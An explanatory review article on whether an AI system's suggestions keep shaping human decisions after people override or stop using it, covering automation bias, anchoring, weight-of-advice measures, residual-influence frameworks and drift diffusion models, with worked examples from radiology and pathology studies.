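# Does an AI System's Influence on Human Decisions Persist After People Take Back Control?

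## What does it mean for an AI's influence to outlast its control?

Many AI systems give advice and leave the final decision to a person. A doctor can reject the system's reading of a scan, a loan officer can ignore its score, and either can switch it off and carry on alone. Whether the system still influences their decisions after that is a question more about human psychology than about machines. It is also part of a wider concern about human autonomy. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists risks to human autonomy among the systemic risks of general-purpose AI, alongside its effects on the labour market.

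Imagine a radiologist who reads chest scans with an AI that marks possible tumours. On one scan the AI marks a small spot as suspicious, but she decides it is an old scar and rejects the AI's reading. Rejecting or reversing an AI's suggestion in a particular decision is called an override. Then the software goes down, and she reads the next ten scans alone. Formally, the AI decided none of the eleven cases, because she overrode it on one and it was not running for the other ten.

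The system may still have affected all eleven decisions. Having seen the mark, she might order a repeat scan in three months where she would otherwise have written "normal", so the suggestion would shape the same decision in which she rejected it. During the handover, the period in which control of the task passes from the AI to her, she has to search whole images again after an hour of looking where the marks directed her, and she may take some time to do it properly. She has adjusted by the tenth scan, but a morning with the system may have taught her to treat small round spots the way it does, which would influence her later unaided decisions too.

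Evidence about one of these situations does not transfer easily to the others. While she is rejecting the mark, it is still on the screen, and hiding it might remove its effect. On the tenth scan there is no mark to hide, so any remaining influence is in her memory, her habits or her sense of what counts as suspicious.

### Having the last word

The radiologist had formal control throughout because she made the final choice on every scan. Formal control is also most of what the law requires. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output and to halt it with a stop button or something similar. Providers must also supply the system in a way that lets overseers "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely on it automatically or too much, though people can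 be aware of this tendency and still give in to it. The article also ties oversight to the period when the system is in use, which on its face excludes the ten scans that the radiologist read alone.

Independence of judgement is harder to legislate for, because it concerns what went into the choice. A rough test is to ask whether the radiologist would have reached the same conclusion if the AI had given the opposite reading, or none. Ji (2026) points out in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that a human operator may remain responsible for a decision while the system redistributes the attention, confidence and responsibility that go into it. Ji also complains that this debate is nearly always about the operator, although the patient, the applicant or the defendant has to live with the result. The complaint has some force here. If the radiologist read a scan alone,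 the record of that decision would not mention an AI, so the patient would have no reason to ask about one.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output and discount evidence against it, is the best-known way for an AI to influence a decision it doesn't control. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had 169 psychology students sort images of fictitious tissue as positive or negative for an invented disease. Each image was made up of 2,500 dark and light cells, and the correct answer depended only on which colour had the majority. For 85 of the students, a simulated AI put a label above each image, but the students made the final choice. The AI was right on 50 of the 60 images and wrong on all ten with a 40/60 split, which were harder than the rest but still clear enough to sort by eye. Students with the AI got 2.21 of these ten wrong on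 average, against 0.69 for the 84 students without it. They went against the AI on most of its errors, but its labels still roughly tripled their mistakes on those images.

Those students show reliance, which means acting on an AI's output while it is available. Influence is broader and can occur without reliance. *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, from the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto, describes one such case. Mandy Rickard, a nurse practitioner, oversaw a model that predicts the severity of hydronephrosis, a kidney condition caused by a blockage of the urinary tract. The model was in a silent trial, in which researchers run a system on real patients without letting it inform their care, so she had no advice to follow. She nonetheless came to anticipate how the model would categorise an ultrasound, and over three years the share of children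 with the condition whom she sent for invasive nuclear scans fell from 80% to 58%. Her team calls this induced belief revision, a shift in a clinician's own judgement through repeated exposure to a model's inputs and outputs, or through collecting and labelling its data. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) cites the same research, though it describes several clinicians rather than one, to support the claim that people can learn from a machine without being fully aware of it.

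It also seems possible to rely on a system without being changed by it. A pharmacist who looks up every dose in a database might have the same knowledge and judgment at the end of the year as at the start.

This matters for measurement because researchers often gauge people's relation to an AI by asking how much they trust it. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, assisted students who got more of the ten images wrong thought the AI was more accurate (a correlation of 0.56). Copying may partly explain the trust, rather than the reverse, since a student who copies a wrong label without checking has no reason to doubt it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) tested AI arguments personalised to the reader. Participants revised judgements they had already reasoned through, but the researchers detected no significant rise in trust, in perceived correctness or competence, or in confidence in the decision.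 Participants who rated their own expertise higher reported more moral trust in the AI but changed their judgements less. Trust may have risen undetected, but unchanged trust ratings are poor evidence that an AI had no influence.

### The same person after two histories

The fall from 80% to 58% compares Rickard with herself three years earlier, so it does not show how much of the change came from the model. Her team calls her improved reading of ultrasounds a direct result of her exposure to the model, and reports no other changes to her practice. But she sees up to 100 children with the condition each month, which could come to 3,600 consultations over the period, and clinicians learn from practice even without AI. Isolating the model's effect would require knowing what share of children she would have sent for scans at the end of those three years had she never seen its output, and nobody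 has that figure.

Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, build a general framework on this comparison, which they call Residual Human States. A person starts in some state, goes through a series of encounters with an AI, and carries a possibly different state into whatever comes next. They write the series of encounters as Γ, which covers the system, the way in which it delivers its help, the tasks, and the time in between. A second series, Γᶜ, is the history chosen for comparison. If τ is the time since the interaction ended and X the person's state, the residual effect is

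ΔX(Γ, Γᶜ; τ) = X(Γ; τ) − X(Γᶜ; τ)

Residual influence is the difference between what a person decides at a stated time after interacting with an AI and what they would have decided at that same time after a specified alternative history, such as one with no AI. Both histories begin with the person in the same state.

The alternative used for comparison can also involve AI. A hospital that has already bought a system may care more about whether doctors reach different conclusions if they see its reading immediately or only after forming their own. Each comparison answers a different question, so the claim that "the AI influenced her" is incomplete unless it specifies the alternative and when the influence was measured.

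No radiologist lives through both histories, so researchers can't observe this quantity for a single person. They instead estimate its average by assigning one group of people to each history, at random if they can, and subtracting one group's mean from the other's.

A hypothetical study shows why the second group is worth including. Some trainee radiologists spend a month reading scans with an AI that readily flags borderline spots, while others read the same scans without it. Everyone judges comparable sets of borderline spots without AI before the month, on its last day, and two months later. The study measures the share of spots they call suspicious each time.

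| | Before | Last day of the month | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the AI | 40% | 46% | 44% |
| Trained without it | 40% | 34% | 40% |
| Residual influence | 0 points | +12 points | +4 points |

A before-and-after comparison of the AI group gives a rise of 46 − 40 = 6 points. Over the same month, however, the other trainees learned that most borderline spots are harmless and became less inclined to flag them. The AI group would presumably have learned the same without the AI, so the residual influence is 46 − 34 = 12 points, twice the before-and-after figure. A before-and-after comparison can also overestimate the influence. If a missed cancer on the ward had made everyone more cautious, and both groups had risen to 46%, the AI group would still show a 6-point rise, but the residual influence would be zero.

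The last column holds another trap. Residual influence drops from 12 points to 4, and it would be easy to report that the AI group had largely recovered. In fact it has hardly moved. The change in the contrast is the change in the AI group minus the change in the comparison group:

(44 − 46) − (40 − 34) = −2 − 6 = −8 points

Only 2 of the 8 points are rebound, the AI group moving back towards its original judgement. The other 6 come from the comparison group, which forgot part of what it had learned. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues give a general form of this decomposition, and their reanalysis of an experiment on psychology misconceptions suggests that the comparison group can account for a large part of such a decline in real data too.

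The framework divides the person's state into competence, judgement or strategy, readiness to rely on AI, motivation and self-monitoring, absorbed biases, and agency. One history can raise some of these and lower others. But researchers observe only answers on a test, which can be ambiguous. Suppose every spot in the trainees' test were a tumour. A group that called more of them suspicious would score higher, but this might be because it had learned to see tumours better or only because it had a laxer decision criterion (it required less evidence before answering "yes"). Researchers can tell these explanations apart only if the test also includes harmless spots.

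The framework is more a vocabulary than a finding. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues acknowledge that its way of comparing outcomes under two histories comes from existing work on causal inference. They chose the four studies they discuss to illustrate the framework's propositions, so these studies cannot show how common residual influence is. The framework usefully requires researchers to state what they are comparing and at what time.

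### A missing tool or a changed person

People often do worse when they lose access to AI, but this is weaker evidence of lasting influence than it looks, because they may just be missing the tool's help. A carpenter without a power saw cuts more slowly, even if using the saw never made them less skilled.

Suppose a trainee finds 90% of fractures with an AI's help and 70% without it. The 20-point gap measures how much the tool helps while she is using it. The gap could be the same whether using the AI has improved her unaided performance, worsened it or left it unchanged, so testing for a lasting effect requires a comparison with similar trainees who never used the AI. If they also find 70%, there is no sign of a lasting effect on this measure, and she is simply missing a useful tool. If they find 78%, using the AI has lowered her unaided score by 8 points. If they find 62%, she has learned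 something from it.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues call the loss displacement and the gain appropriation. They use preservation for the case in which the AI improves assisted work and leaves later competence as it would have been without the AI. To claim preservation, researchers must show that any later difference falls within a margin they have justified in advance as too small to matter. Failing to find a statistically significant difference is not enough, because a small or noisy study is likely to miss a real one.

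The underlying distinction predates current AI. In *Partners in Cognition*, Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991) separated effects *with* a technology, which people benefit from while working with it, from effects *of* a technology, which appear when they later work without it. They called the useful part of what remains a cognitive residue, and argued that both kinds of effect depend on how mindfully people engage with the technology.

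Perkins (1993), one of the three, later questioned how much weight to give the unaided person. *Person-plus* uses the example of a student who keeps well-organised notes on medieval history. Most theories of learning count only what is in the student's head. Perkins proposes counting the student and the notebook together, as the "person-plus", and asking how easily this combined system can get at what it needs. If the student can find the answer quickly, it matters little whether it was stored in memory or in the notebook. He concedes that a notebook and a good memory are not interchangeable in every respect, but he thinks schools are far too attached to testing the "person-solo", since almost nobody works that way after leaving school.

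This is a serious objection to treating every unaided test as the true measure of a person. A radiologist who will always have a working AI may not need to match the unaided skill of her predecessors, just as she does not need to develop film. The objection is much weaker where her job is to check the AI. To notice its errors she needs an independent judgement to compare with its output, and if her judgement has come to resemble the AI's, she will tend to miss the same things. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues take roughly this view. They think unaided performance matters when people have to interpret, challenge or recover from what a system does, or go on without equivalent help, but they do not regard it as superior in itself. The abilities people need in those situations vary by role, and the framework does not specify them.

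The size of a residual influence also doesn't determine whether it is good or bad. Some of it is ordinary learning, as when a trainee picks up from an AI a sign of early disease that her teachers never mentioned. Some is bias inheritance, in which people repeat an AI's systematic error in later decisions made without it. Much of it may be neutral, such as a habit of describing the left lung before the right. Classifying a real case requires information that the formula doesn't include. Rickard's lower rate of nuclear scans spared children an invasive procedure, and SickKids presents the change as a benefit to them. It would be less clearly a benefit if some of the children she no longer sent had obstructions that a scan would have caught. Her team is wary and suggests limiting a clinician's exposure to a model under trial, especially where one person provides most of the critical care.

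### The assisted-then-unaided design

The standard way to test whether an AI influences later decisions is an experiment with two groups and two phases. In the assisted phase, one group does a task with suggestions from an AI and the other does the same task without them. In the unaided phase, neither group gets suggestions. Any difference between the groups in the unaided phase is an estimate of residual influence, because the never-assisted group is used to approximate what the assisted group would have decided if it had never had the AI's suggestions.

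Vicente and Matute used this design in the second of their three experiments, again with the tissue images. Of 199 participants, 100 sorted 60 images with the biased AI and 99 sorted them without it. Both groups then sorted 25 more without help. The comparison group had practised as much as the assisted group and had as much reason to be tired or bored, so neither practice nor fatigue can easily explain a difference in the unaided phase. The AI's errors were also confined to one kind of image. People who had absorbed its rule should make mistakes mainly on that kind, while carelessness would tend to spread mistakes across all the images. Without such a pattern, a worse score in the unaided phase could have many explanations.

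In their third experiment, 98 people sorted 40 images with the AI and then 40 alone, while 99 did the reverse. This let the researchers test whether practising alone first protects people from the AI's errors later. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues treat order effects as one testable form of path dependence, in which the same two experiences leave a person in a different state depending on which came first. The third experiment does not test this cleanly, because one group finishes with the AI's labels on the screen and the other without them.

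Random assignment keeps groups comparable only as long as people stay in the study. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), an experiment with fraction problems in which the AI group lost access to the AI before the final test, reports signs that more people dropped out of the control group than out of the AI group. It acknowledges that this may have inflated the gap between the groups. Working through fractions without help is tedious, and the people who struggle most may be the most likely to quit, which would make the control group look better than it was at the start.

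The timing of the exam also limits what the design can show. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalyse one classroom experiment in which pupils sat the unaided exam minutes after the assisted practice, in the same session. They treat the results as evidence about very short-term performance and decline to draw conclusions about lasting retention. In the formula, such a test fixes τ at a few minutes, and the value at two months could be larger, smaller or zero.

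## Does a suggestion still shape the decision after it is rejected?

A number can influence people's estimates even when they know it is worthless, which suggests that overriding an AI's suggestion does not fully remove its effect on that decision. Experiments with AI also suggest this, but the main ones average results across accepted and rejected suggestions, so they are weaker evidence about overrides than they first appear.

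### Ruling out a number and still using it

Psychologists call this effect anchoring. A value seen earlier shifts a later judgement towards it, even when people know that the value is uninformative. In the best-known demonstration, from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 and rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. Collins (2025) recounts in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* that people who saw 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw 65 estimated 45%. The estimates differed by 20 points, about 36% of the 55-point difference between the numbers on the wheel.

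The above-or-below question makes this experiment resemble an override. Most people who saw 65 presumably answered "below", since their estimates came out at 45%. That means they ruled out 65 as the correct figure, but it still influenced their estimates.

One explanation is that people start from the number and adjust away from it, but stop too early. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, by Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, reports no evidence for this kind of adjustment. Another explanation is that considering a number brings to mind facts that fit it. Someone considering whether 65% of African countries belong to the UN may think of several that do, and still have them in mind when she makes her own estimate. If this is right, a suggestion could still affect a decision after it is rejected. For example, a radiologist who checks whether a spot might be a tumour will look for an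 irregular edge, and may still have that edge in mind after deciding that the spot is a scar.

### The judge and the advisor

Psychologists mostly study advice using a set-up called the judge–advisor system, which Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley introduced in 1995. Treffenstädt's *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (2017) describes how a participant, called the judge, makes an estimate alone, sees an advisor's estimate, and then gives a final one. The judge has full control over the final answer, like a doctor who can overrule an AI. In many of these experiments, the advice comes from a list of computer-generated numbers or earlier participants' answers, with no human advisor in the room.

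Researchers usually summarise the result as the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the judge moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist thinks that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells. An AI estimates 60%, which looks far too high to her, and she settles on 45%. She might well say that she rejected the AI's estimate, since she stayed much closer to her own, but she moved a quarter of the way towards it. Her weight of advice is therefore (45 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.25. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 40%, 1 if she had switched to 60%, and −0.25 if she had reacted against the suggestion and gone down to 35%.

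The measure is undefined when the first estimate and the advice coincide. It also doesn't work for yes-or-no decisions. For those, researchers can only count how often the final answer matches the advice, so they miss any shift too small to change the answer. Even a weight of zero doesn't rule out influence, because advice can change how confident people are in an estimate they keep. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, treat shifts in confidence as a second way of using advice.

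How much weight advice deserves depends on how good it is. If the judge's and the advisor's errors are independent and average out to zero, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is

best weight = V(judge) / (V(judge) + V(advisor))

where V is the variance of each one's errors. Two equally reliable estimates should count for half each. If the advisor's errors have four times the variance of the judge's, the advice deserves a weight of 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, and as advice approaches pure noise, its proper weight approaches zero.

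*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) found that people gave more weight to their own opinion than to an advisor's, and the average weight of advice in this literature is typically about 0.3. This may be because people know the reasons behind their own opinion but not those behind the advice, or because they overrate themselves. In either case, we would expect them to have little trouble ignoring worthless advice.

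### Advice that people know is worthless

People have trouble ignoring advice they have been told is useless, according to *On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017). In four experiments, participants made numerical estimates and received advice that the researchers introduced as useless. *Context of advice* describes the advice as coming from a random number generator, so giving it any weight was a mistake. Participants' estimates still moved systematically towards it. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for how far participants used the advice intentionally, and the part due to anchoring did not depend on the advice's quality.

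The last result matters most for overrides because it suggests that advice affects people in two ways. They deliberately give it some weight, which they can reduce if they think the advice is poor. It also acts as an anchor, pulling their judgment toward it equally whether the advice is good or bad. If so, rejecting a suggestion would remove the deliberate weight but not the anchoring effect.

Some participants may not have believed the researchers. An earlier dissertation on the same effect, Schultze (2010), *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* ("the overuse of invalid advice"), gives this objection some support. Participants did not completely discount numbers that were supposedly random and computer-generated, and Schultze attributes this partly to their misjudging how valid the numbers were. Someone who suspects that the numbers contain a hint has a reason to use them. He attributes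 the rest to people testing whether the number could be right and recalling knowledge that fits it, which is the second explanation of anchoring above. The 2017 experiments partly answer the objection, because a participant who secretly trusted the numbers would presumably have used them on purpose.

Politeness is a less likely explanation. Treffenstädt discusses the proposal that judges give advice a token weight because an advisor they ignore might stop helping, but that concern doesn't apply when the advice comes from a random number generator.

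An AI's suggestion could influence people more than a random number does, because it may come with reasons and people may examine it more closely before they reject it. It could also influence them less, because they may know a lot about the case they are deciding, whereas few people know how many African countries are in the UN.

### Pathologists with a fallible AI

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports the AI experiment closest to the judge–advisor design. In it, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task on the same images with predictions from a working AI that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

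Without the countdown, the AI's predictions reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. In a regression that predicted the experts' final estimates, the AI's predictions had nearly as much weight as the experts' own first estimates (coefficients of 0.44 and 0.55). When the AI's prediction was further from the truth than the expert's first estimate, its coefficient was lower, at 0.30, but still clearly above zero.

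Some experts probably mistook bad predictions for good ones and followed them deliberately, so the 0.30 doesn't establish that experts can't disregard bad advice. The researchers sorted the predictions into good and bad afterwards, using correct answers the experts didn't have.

The study also lacked a group that repeated the task without AI. Even if the experts had never seen the AI's predictions, their second estimates would have differed from their first, because these judgements are noisy, and would still have tended towards the true percentage. The AI's predictions also tend towards the true percentage, so a regression could give them a positive coefficient even if they had no influence.

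Rosbach and colleagues also report an average reliance of 0.51 on a modified weight of advice that always falls between 0 and 1:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

This version ignores the direction of the change, which is a problem when studying overrides. For example, the pathologist first estimated 40% and then saw an AI estimate of 60%. If she reacts against it and lowers her estimate to 30%, her ordinary weight of advice is −0.5, but the modified formula gives 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25. That positive value would count as reliance on the AI, even though she moved away from its estimate.

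Some revisions also crossed the minimum of 25% tumour cells required for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of 560 assisted estimates (about 7%), an expert who had been on the correct side of this threshold switched to the wrong side, in line with a wrong AI prediction. In 29 others, a correct prediction led an expert to fix a mistake. The 7% understates how often experts switch when they start out correct and the AI is wrong, because the 560 estimates also include every case in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong.

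The experts usually kept to their own side of the threshold when the AI disagreed. These cases are real overrides, but Rosbach and colleagues don't report whether the experts' percentages still moved towards the AI's. They have published the participants' data, so someone could check.

### Recruiters who thought little of the AI

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen applicants for 16 occupations. In each trial, participants had to choose three of five candidates. Two candidates were White and two belonged to one other racial group, and the researchers had matched these four on the quality of their work histories. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded trials in which people chose him. In each of the remaining 1,526 trials, the participant therefore had to favour one group, choosing two of its candidates and one from the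 other.

Participants first chose without AI and then with simulated AI recommendations, some neutral and some biased. For high-status jobs, the estimated probability that they favoured the White candidates was 49% without AI. It rose to 90% when the AI recommended only the White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the other candidates.

After the tasks, participants rated the quality and importance of the recommendations. Those who rated the quality as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-White candidates than when they had no recommendations. Among participants who called the recommendations unimportant, an extreme bias changed choices by only 4% on average when it matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49.3% when it ran against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the stereotypical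 bias was more obvious and so easier to resist.

These results show that a low opinion of an AI is poor protection against its influence, but not that rejected recommendations had an effect. Participants can think a system is bad in general and still accept its recommendation on a particular screen, and a single rating at the end can't reveal which recommendations they rejected. The analysis of the ratings was also exploratory, meant to find patterns worth testing rather than to confirm a prediction. Because the outcome measure was only which group got two places, it can't distinguish participants who hesitated before rejecting the recommendation from those who were never tempted.

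The matched candidates make the shifts easier to understand. If two applicants seem equally good and the person choosing has four minutes to decide, even a mediocre system's recommendation can break the tie. The recommendation might have much less influence when one candidate is obviously better.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A suggestion can also change whether people answer at all. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Participants saw six questions about small visual details in films, such as the vehicle a character drives, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong.

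In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult one. In a replication, they declined 44% and 3%. The final experiment displayed the AI's answer automatically, and participants with no money at stake declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI. Across the experiments, participants without a financial incentive got 27.5% of the questions right on their own and 9.2% with the AI. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it rose from about 30 to 76 on a scale of 100.

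Paying participants for accuracy helped somewhat. In the final experiment, participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. Those with the AI declined 7% of the questions, still far below the 39% in the group without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough. But copying would also make "I don't know" disappear, because anyone who types in the AI's answer has answered. An influence that survives rejection would show up in people who dismissed the AI's answer and then guessed where they would otherwise have left a blank. Such people may well exist. Since the advice was almost always wrong, most of the correct answers in the AI groups must have come from people who went against it or, where consulting it was optional, never asked. But the researchers report the share of blanks over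 all answers, without separating people who copied the advice from those who rejected it.

### Moving towards advice can be reasonable

The strongest objection to much of this research is that people who move towards an AI's answer may just be learning from it. Collins raises this objection to a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, in which crowdworkers predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that an AI was 85% accurate and chose training examples that matched this figure. They then reversed some of the AI's predictions in the main task, where its accuracy was 58%. Collins thinks the workers who followed its wrong predictions were sensibly using what the researchers had told them, even though their behaviour looked like anchoring. He also notes that every change to the procedure that made workers less likely to follow wrong recommendations also made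 them less likely to follow correct ones. In his view, the more common problem with good algorithms is that people depart from them too much.

The objection is reasonable for all of the AI experiments above. The pathologists' AI improved their accuracy. The recruiters had little reason to choose one matched candidate over another until they received the AI's suggestion. The people who answered film questions did badly with the AI, but they could hardly have known that the researchers had picked questions it would get wrong. In the final experiment, which had money at stake, 14% of the AI group's answers were right, 7% were blank and about 79% were wrong. The group lost an average of 6.5 cents per question, compared with about 0.7 cents for the group without AI. The AI group's larger losses don't mean it was irrational to trust the AI's answers.

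The objection also applies to overrides, though less obviously. Suppose the radiologist thinks a spot has a 4% chance of being a tumour. The AI then marks it, and she knows that the AI marks 80% of tumours and 20% of harmless spots. The mark is four times as likely if the spot is a tumour, so the odds rise from 4:96 to 16:96, a probability of about 14%. She still thinks the spot is probably a scar and rejects the AI's reading, but she orders a repeat scan that she wouldn't have ordered at 4%. The rejected suggestion changed her decision without any mistake on her part.

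She rejected the mark but still used it as evidence, so the objection doesn't show that influence ends with an override. But researchers can call this influence a bias only if they design the study so that the suggestion deserves no weight, or so that they know how much weight it deserves.

A number from a wheel contains no information about the UN, so a careful reasoner who knows how it was produced should give the same estimate after seeing a 10 as after seeing a 65. The experiments with useless advice are therefore stronger evidence of anchoring than the ones with AI, even though they are further from real use.

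Researchers can also tell people that a suggestion is wrong, but a wrong suggestion can still be informative. An AI's estimate of 60% tumour cells may be wrong because the true figure is 57%, in which case an answer near 60% is still sensible. In a choice between two options, knowing that the advice is wrong reveals the correct answer. The test works best if people learn that the suggestion has nothing to do with the case, for example because it belongs to another patient's image.

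Another test varies when people see the AI's estimate. One group sees it before making their own estimate, and the other sees it afterward and can then revise. Both groups end up with the same information, so an ideal reasoner would reach the same conclusion in either order. A difference between the groups can't come from the content of the advice. But it wouldn't show which group was biased, because people who see the AI's estimate first may be anchored by it, while people who estimate first may stick too closely to their own number.

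### Looking only at the rejected suggestions

The studies differ in how much they can show about overrides in particular.

| Study | What people saw | Does it isolate rejected suggestions? |
|---|---|---|
| Schultze and colleagues (2017) | Advice introduced as useless | Nearly: people had reason to reject all of it, though they did not choose to |
| Rosbach and colleagues | AI predictions of mixed quality | No: average weights, plus a count of switches across a threshold |
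| Wilson and colleagues | Neutral or biased recommendations | No: it separates people by their opinion of the AI, not trials by whether they rejected it |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | AI answers that were almost always wrong | No: average share of blanks over all answers |

Researchers cannot reliably fix this by analysing only the rejected suggestions, because people choose which ones to reject, and this can badly distort the comparison. Suppose that, without AI, half of a group of pathologists estimate that an image contains 30% tumour cells and half estimate 54%, for an average of 42%. An AI then shows them all an estimate of 60%. Those at 54% accept it, while those at 30% reject it but raise their own estimate to 33%. An analyst who looks only at the rejections finds an average of 33%, well below the unaided 42%, and might conclude that the AI lowered these pathologists' estimates, when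 it actually raised them by three points.

Researchers could detect the drift by asking for a first estimate before showing the advice, provided that another group with similar first estimates also answered twice without seeing any advice. They could also give every participant the same compelling reason to reject the advice. For example, they could show each pathologist an AI estimate, high or low at random, and then explain that the software had loaded the wrong patient's image. Nobody would then have a good reason to use the estimate as evidence. If those who saw the high number still gave higher final estimates, the AI's suggestion would have influenced their decisions even though it was irrelevant to the patient.

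## What happens between the suggestion and the choice, and during a handover?

The experiments above mostly record what people decided with and without a suggestion. But a suggestion can affect people in different ways while they are deciding and still lead to the same answer. Psychologists study the decision process with models of how evidence builds up and with recordings of people's eye and hand movements. Most of their work involves simple choices without any AI, so applying it to overrides takes some inference.

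### Evidence builds up to a threshold

Evidence accumulation models treat a decision as a running total. Each new piece of evidence pushes the total towards one option or the other, and the person answers when it reaches a limit. The standard version for choices between two options is the drift diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff developed from earlier models of random walks, according to *Neural Substrates of the Drift-Diffusion Model in Brain Disorders*. Falandays, Spevack and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface*, write it as

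x(t + 1) = x(t) + A + W

where x is the total at time t, A is the average evidence per step and W is random noise. A is the drift rate. The total before any evidence arrives is the starting point, and the totals at which the person answers are the thresholds.

Suppose a radiologist is looking at a spot that is probably a scar. She calls it suspicious if her total reaches +10 and harmless if it reaches −10. She starts at 0, the evidence averages −1 per second, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4 per second. If the noise in the first four seconds is +3, −5, +2 and −6, her total goes to +2, −4, −3 and then −10, and she calls the spot harmless. With different noise, the same spot could take her to +10. If evidence flows in continuously, the probability of this is

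P(suspicious) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2Aa/s²)) = 1 / (1 + e^1.25) ≈ 22%

where a is the distance from 0 to each threshold and s is the standard deviation of the noise.

Suppose an AI marks the spot as suspicious before she looks. The mark could move her starting point to +3, so that she starts out leaning towards "suspicious". With the same noise as before, her total would be −7 after four seconds, and she would still be undecided. Alternatively, the mark could weaken the drift to −0.45, perhaps because she now counts a slightly uneven edge as a sign of a tumour. It could also make her less thorough because the AI has already checked the scan, which would bring both thresholds in to 4.5.

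| Effect of the mark | Share of "suspicious" answers | Average time to answer "suspicious" | Average time to answer "harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | 22% | 5.5 s | 5.5 s |
| Starting point moves to +3 | 36% | 4.2 s | 6.6 s |
| Drift weakens to −0.45 | 36% | 6.1 s | 6.1 s |
| Thresholds move to ±4.5 | 36% | 1.2 s | 1.2 s |

Each change raises the share of "suspicious" answers by the same 14 points, so nobody could tell from her answers alone which one occurred, but how long she takes to answer would help. If the mark moves her starting point, she agrees with the AI quickly and overrides it slowly, because she has to overcome her initial lean toward its answer. If the mark weakens the drift, both answers take slightly longer. If it makes her less thorough, both come much faster, so a quick and confident-looking override could be a sign of the AI's influence.

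Researchers can learn almost none of this from a single override, because the noise makes decision times vary widely. They need many decisions, including ones on similar spots without a mark. Fitting the model to real data is also harder than the table suggests. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of these models in traffic research, warns that a change in the estimate of the starting point, drift or threshold can be offset by changes in the other estimates. The same applies to the time people spend on things other than deciding, such as pressing a button. A real suggestion might also change more than one of these at once.

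Researchers have begun to apply these models to decisions involving AI. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) proposes using them to study AI-assisted decisions, and argues that AI that is too effortless to use shifts people's starting point. That is plausible and close to what anchoring would predict, but more frequent agreement alone wouldn't show it, because any of the three changes could produce it. *A race to belief* (2025) fitted the model to choices between an AI and a human informant. The starting point was nearly neutral (0.52, where 0.5 favours neither), while the drift favoured the AI for questions of knowledge and the human for social questions, so the preference seems to have developed during the decision. But choosing whom to ask is a different task from rejecting an answer, so the result doesn't settle which part of the decision a suggestion affects.

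### Catching a decision halfway

Software can influence a choice without recommending anything, simply by timing when it prompts a person to choose. Falandays and colleagues describe an experiment by Philip Pärnamets and colleagues, who asked people moral questions such as whether murder is ever justifiable. An eye tracker recorded where participants looked as they considered two answers on a screen. The computer randomly picked one answer as the target. Once participants had looked at the target for at least 750 milliseconds and the other answer for at least 250 milliseconds, the computer prompted them to choose immediately. They chose the target 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

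One explanation is a version of the drift diffusion model in which people partly discount the option they aren't looking at. Suppose they count it at half its value. If both answers are worth 0.5, looking at the left one produces a drift towards it proportional to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and looking at the right one produces an equal drift the other way. But if the left answer is worth 0.2 and the right one 0.8, looking at the left one gives 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.2, so the drift still favours the right one. Where people look should therefore matter most when they have no strong preference.

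Falandays and colleagues simulated 50,000 decisions between equally good answers and 50,000 in which one answer was much better. The simulated participants chose the target in 56% of the balanced decisions and 52% of the unbalanced ones. The researchers conclude that the timing of a prompt influences only relatively balanced choices. "Only" is a little strong, because 52% of 50,000 decisions is too far from half to be chance, but the effect on unbalanced choices was clearly smaller. In their comparison with real people, participants chose the target 52.3% of the time on moral questions that divided the student population roughly evenly, and 49% of the time on other questions, which the researchers hadn't balanced.

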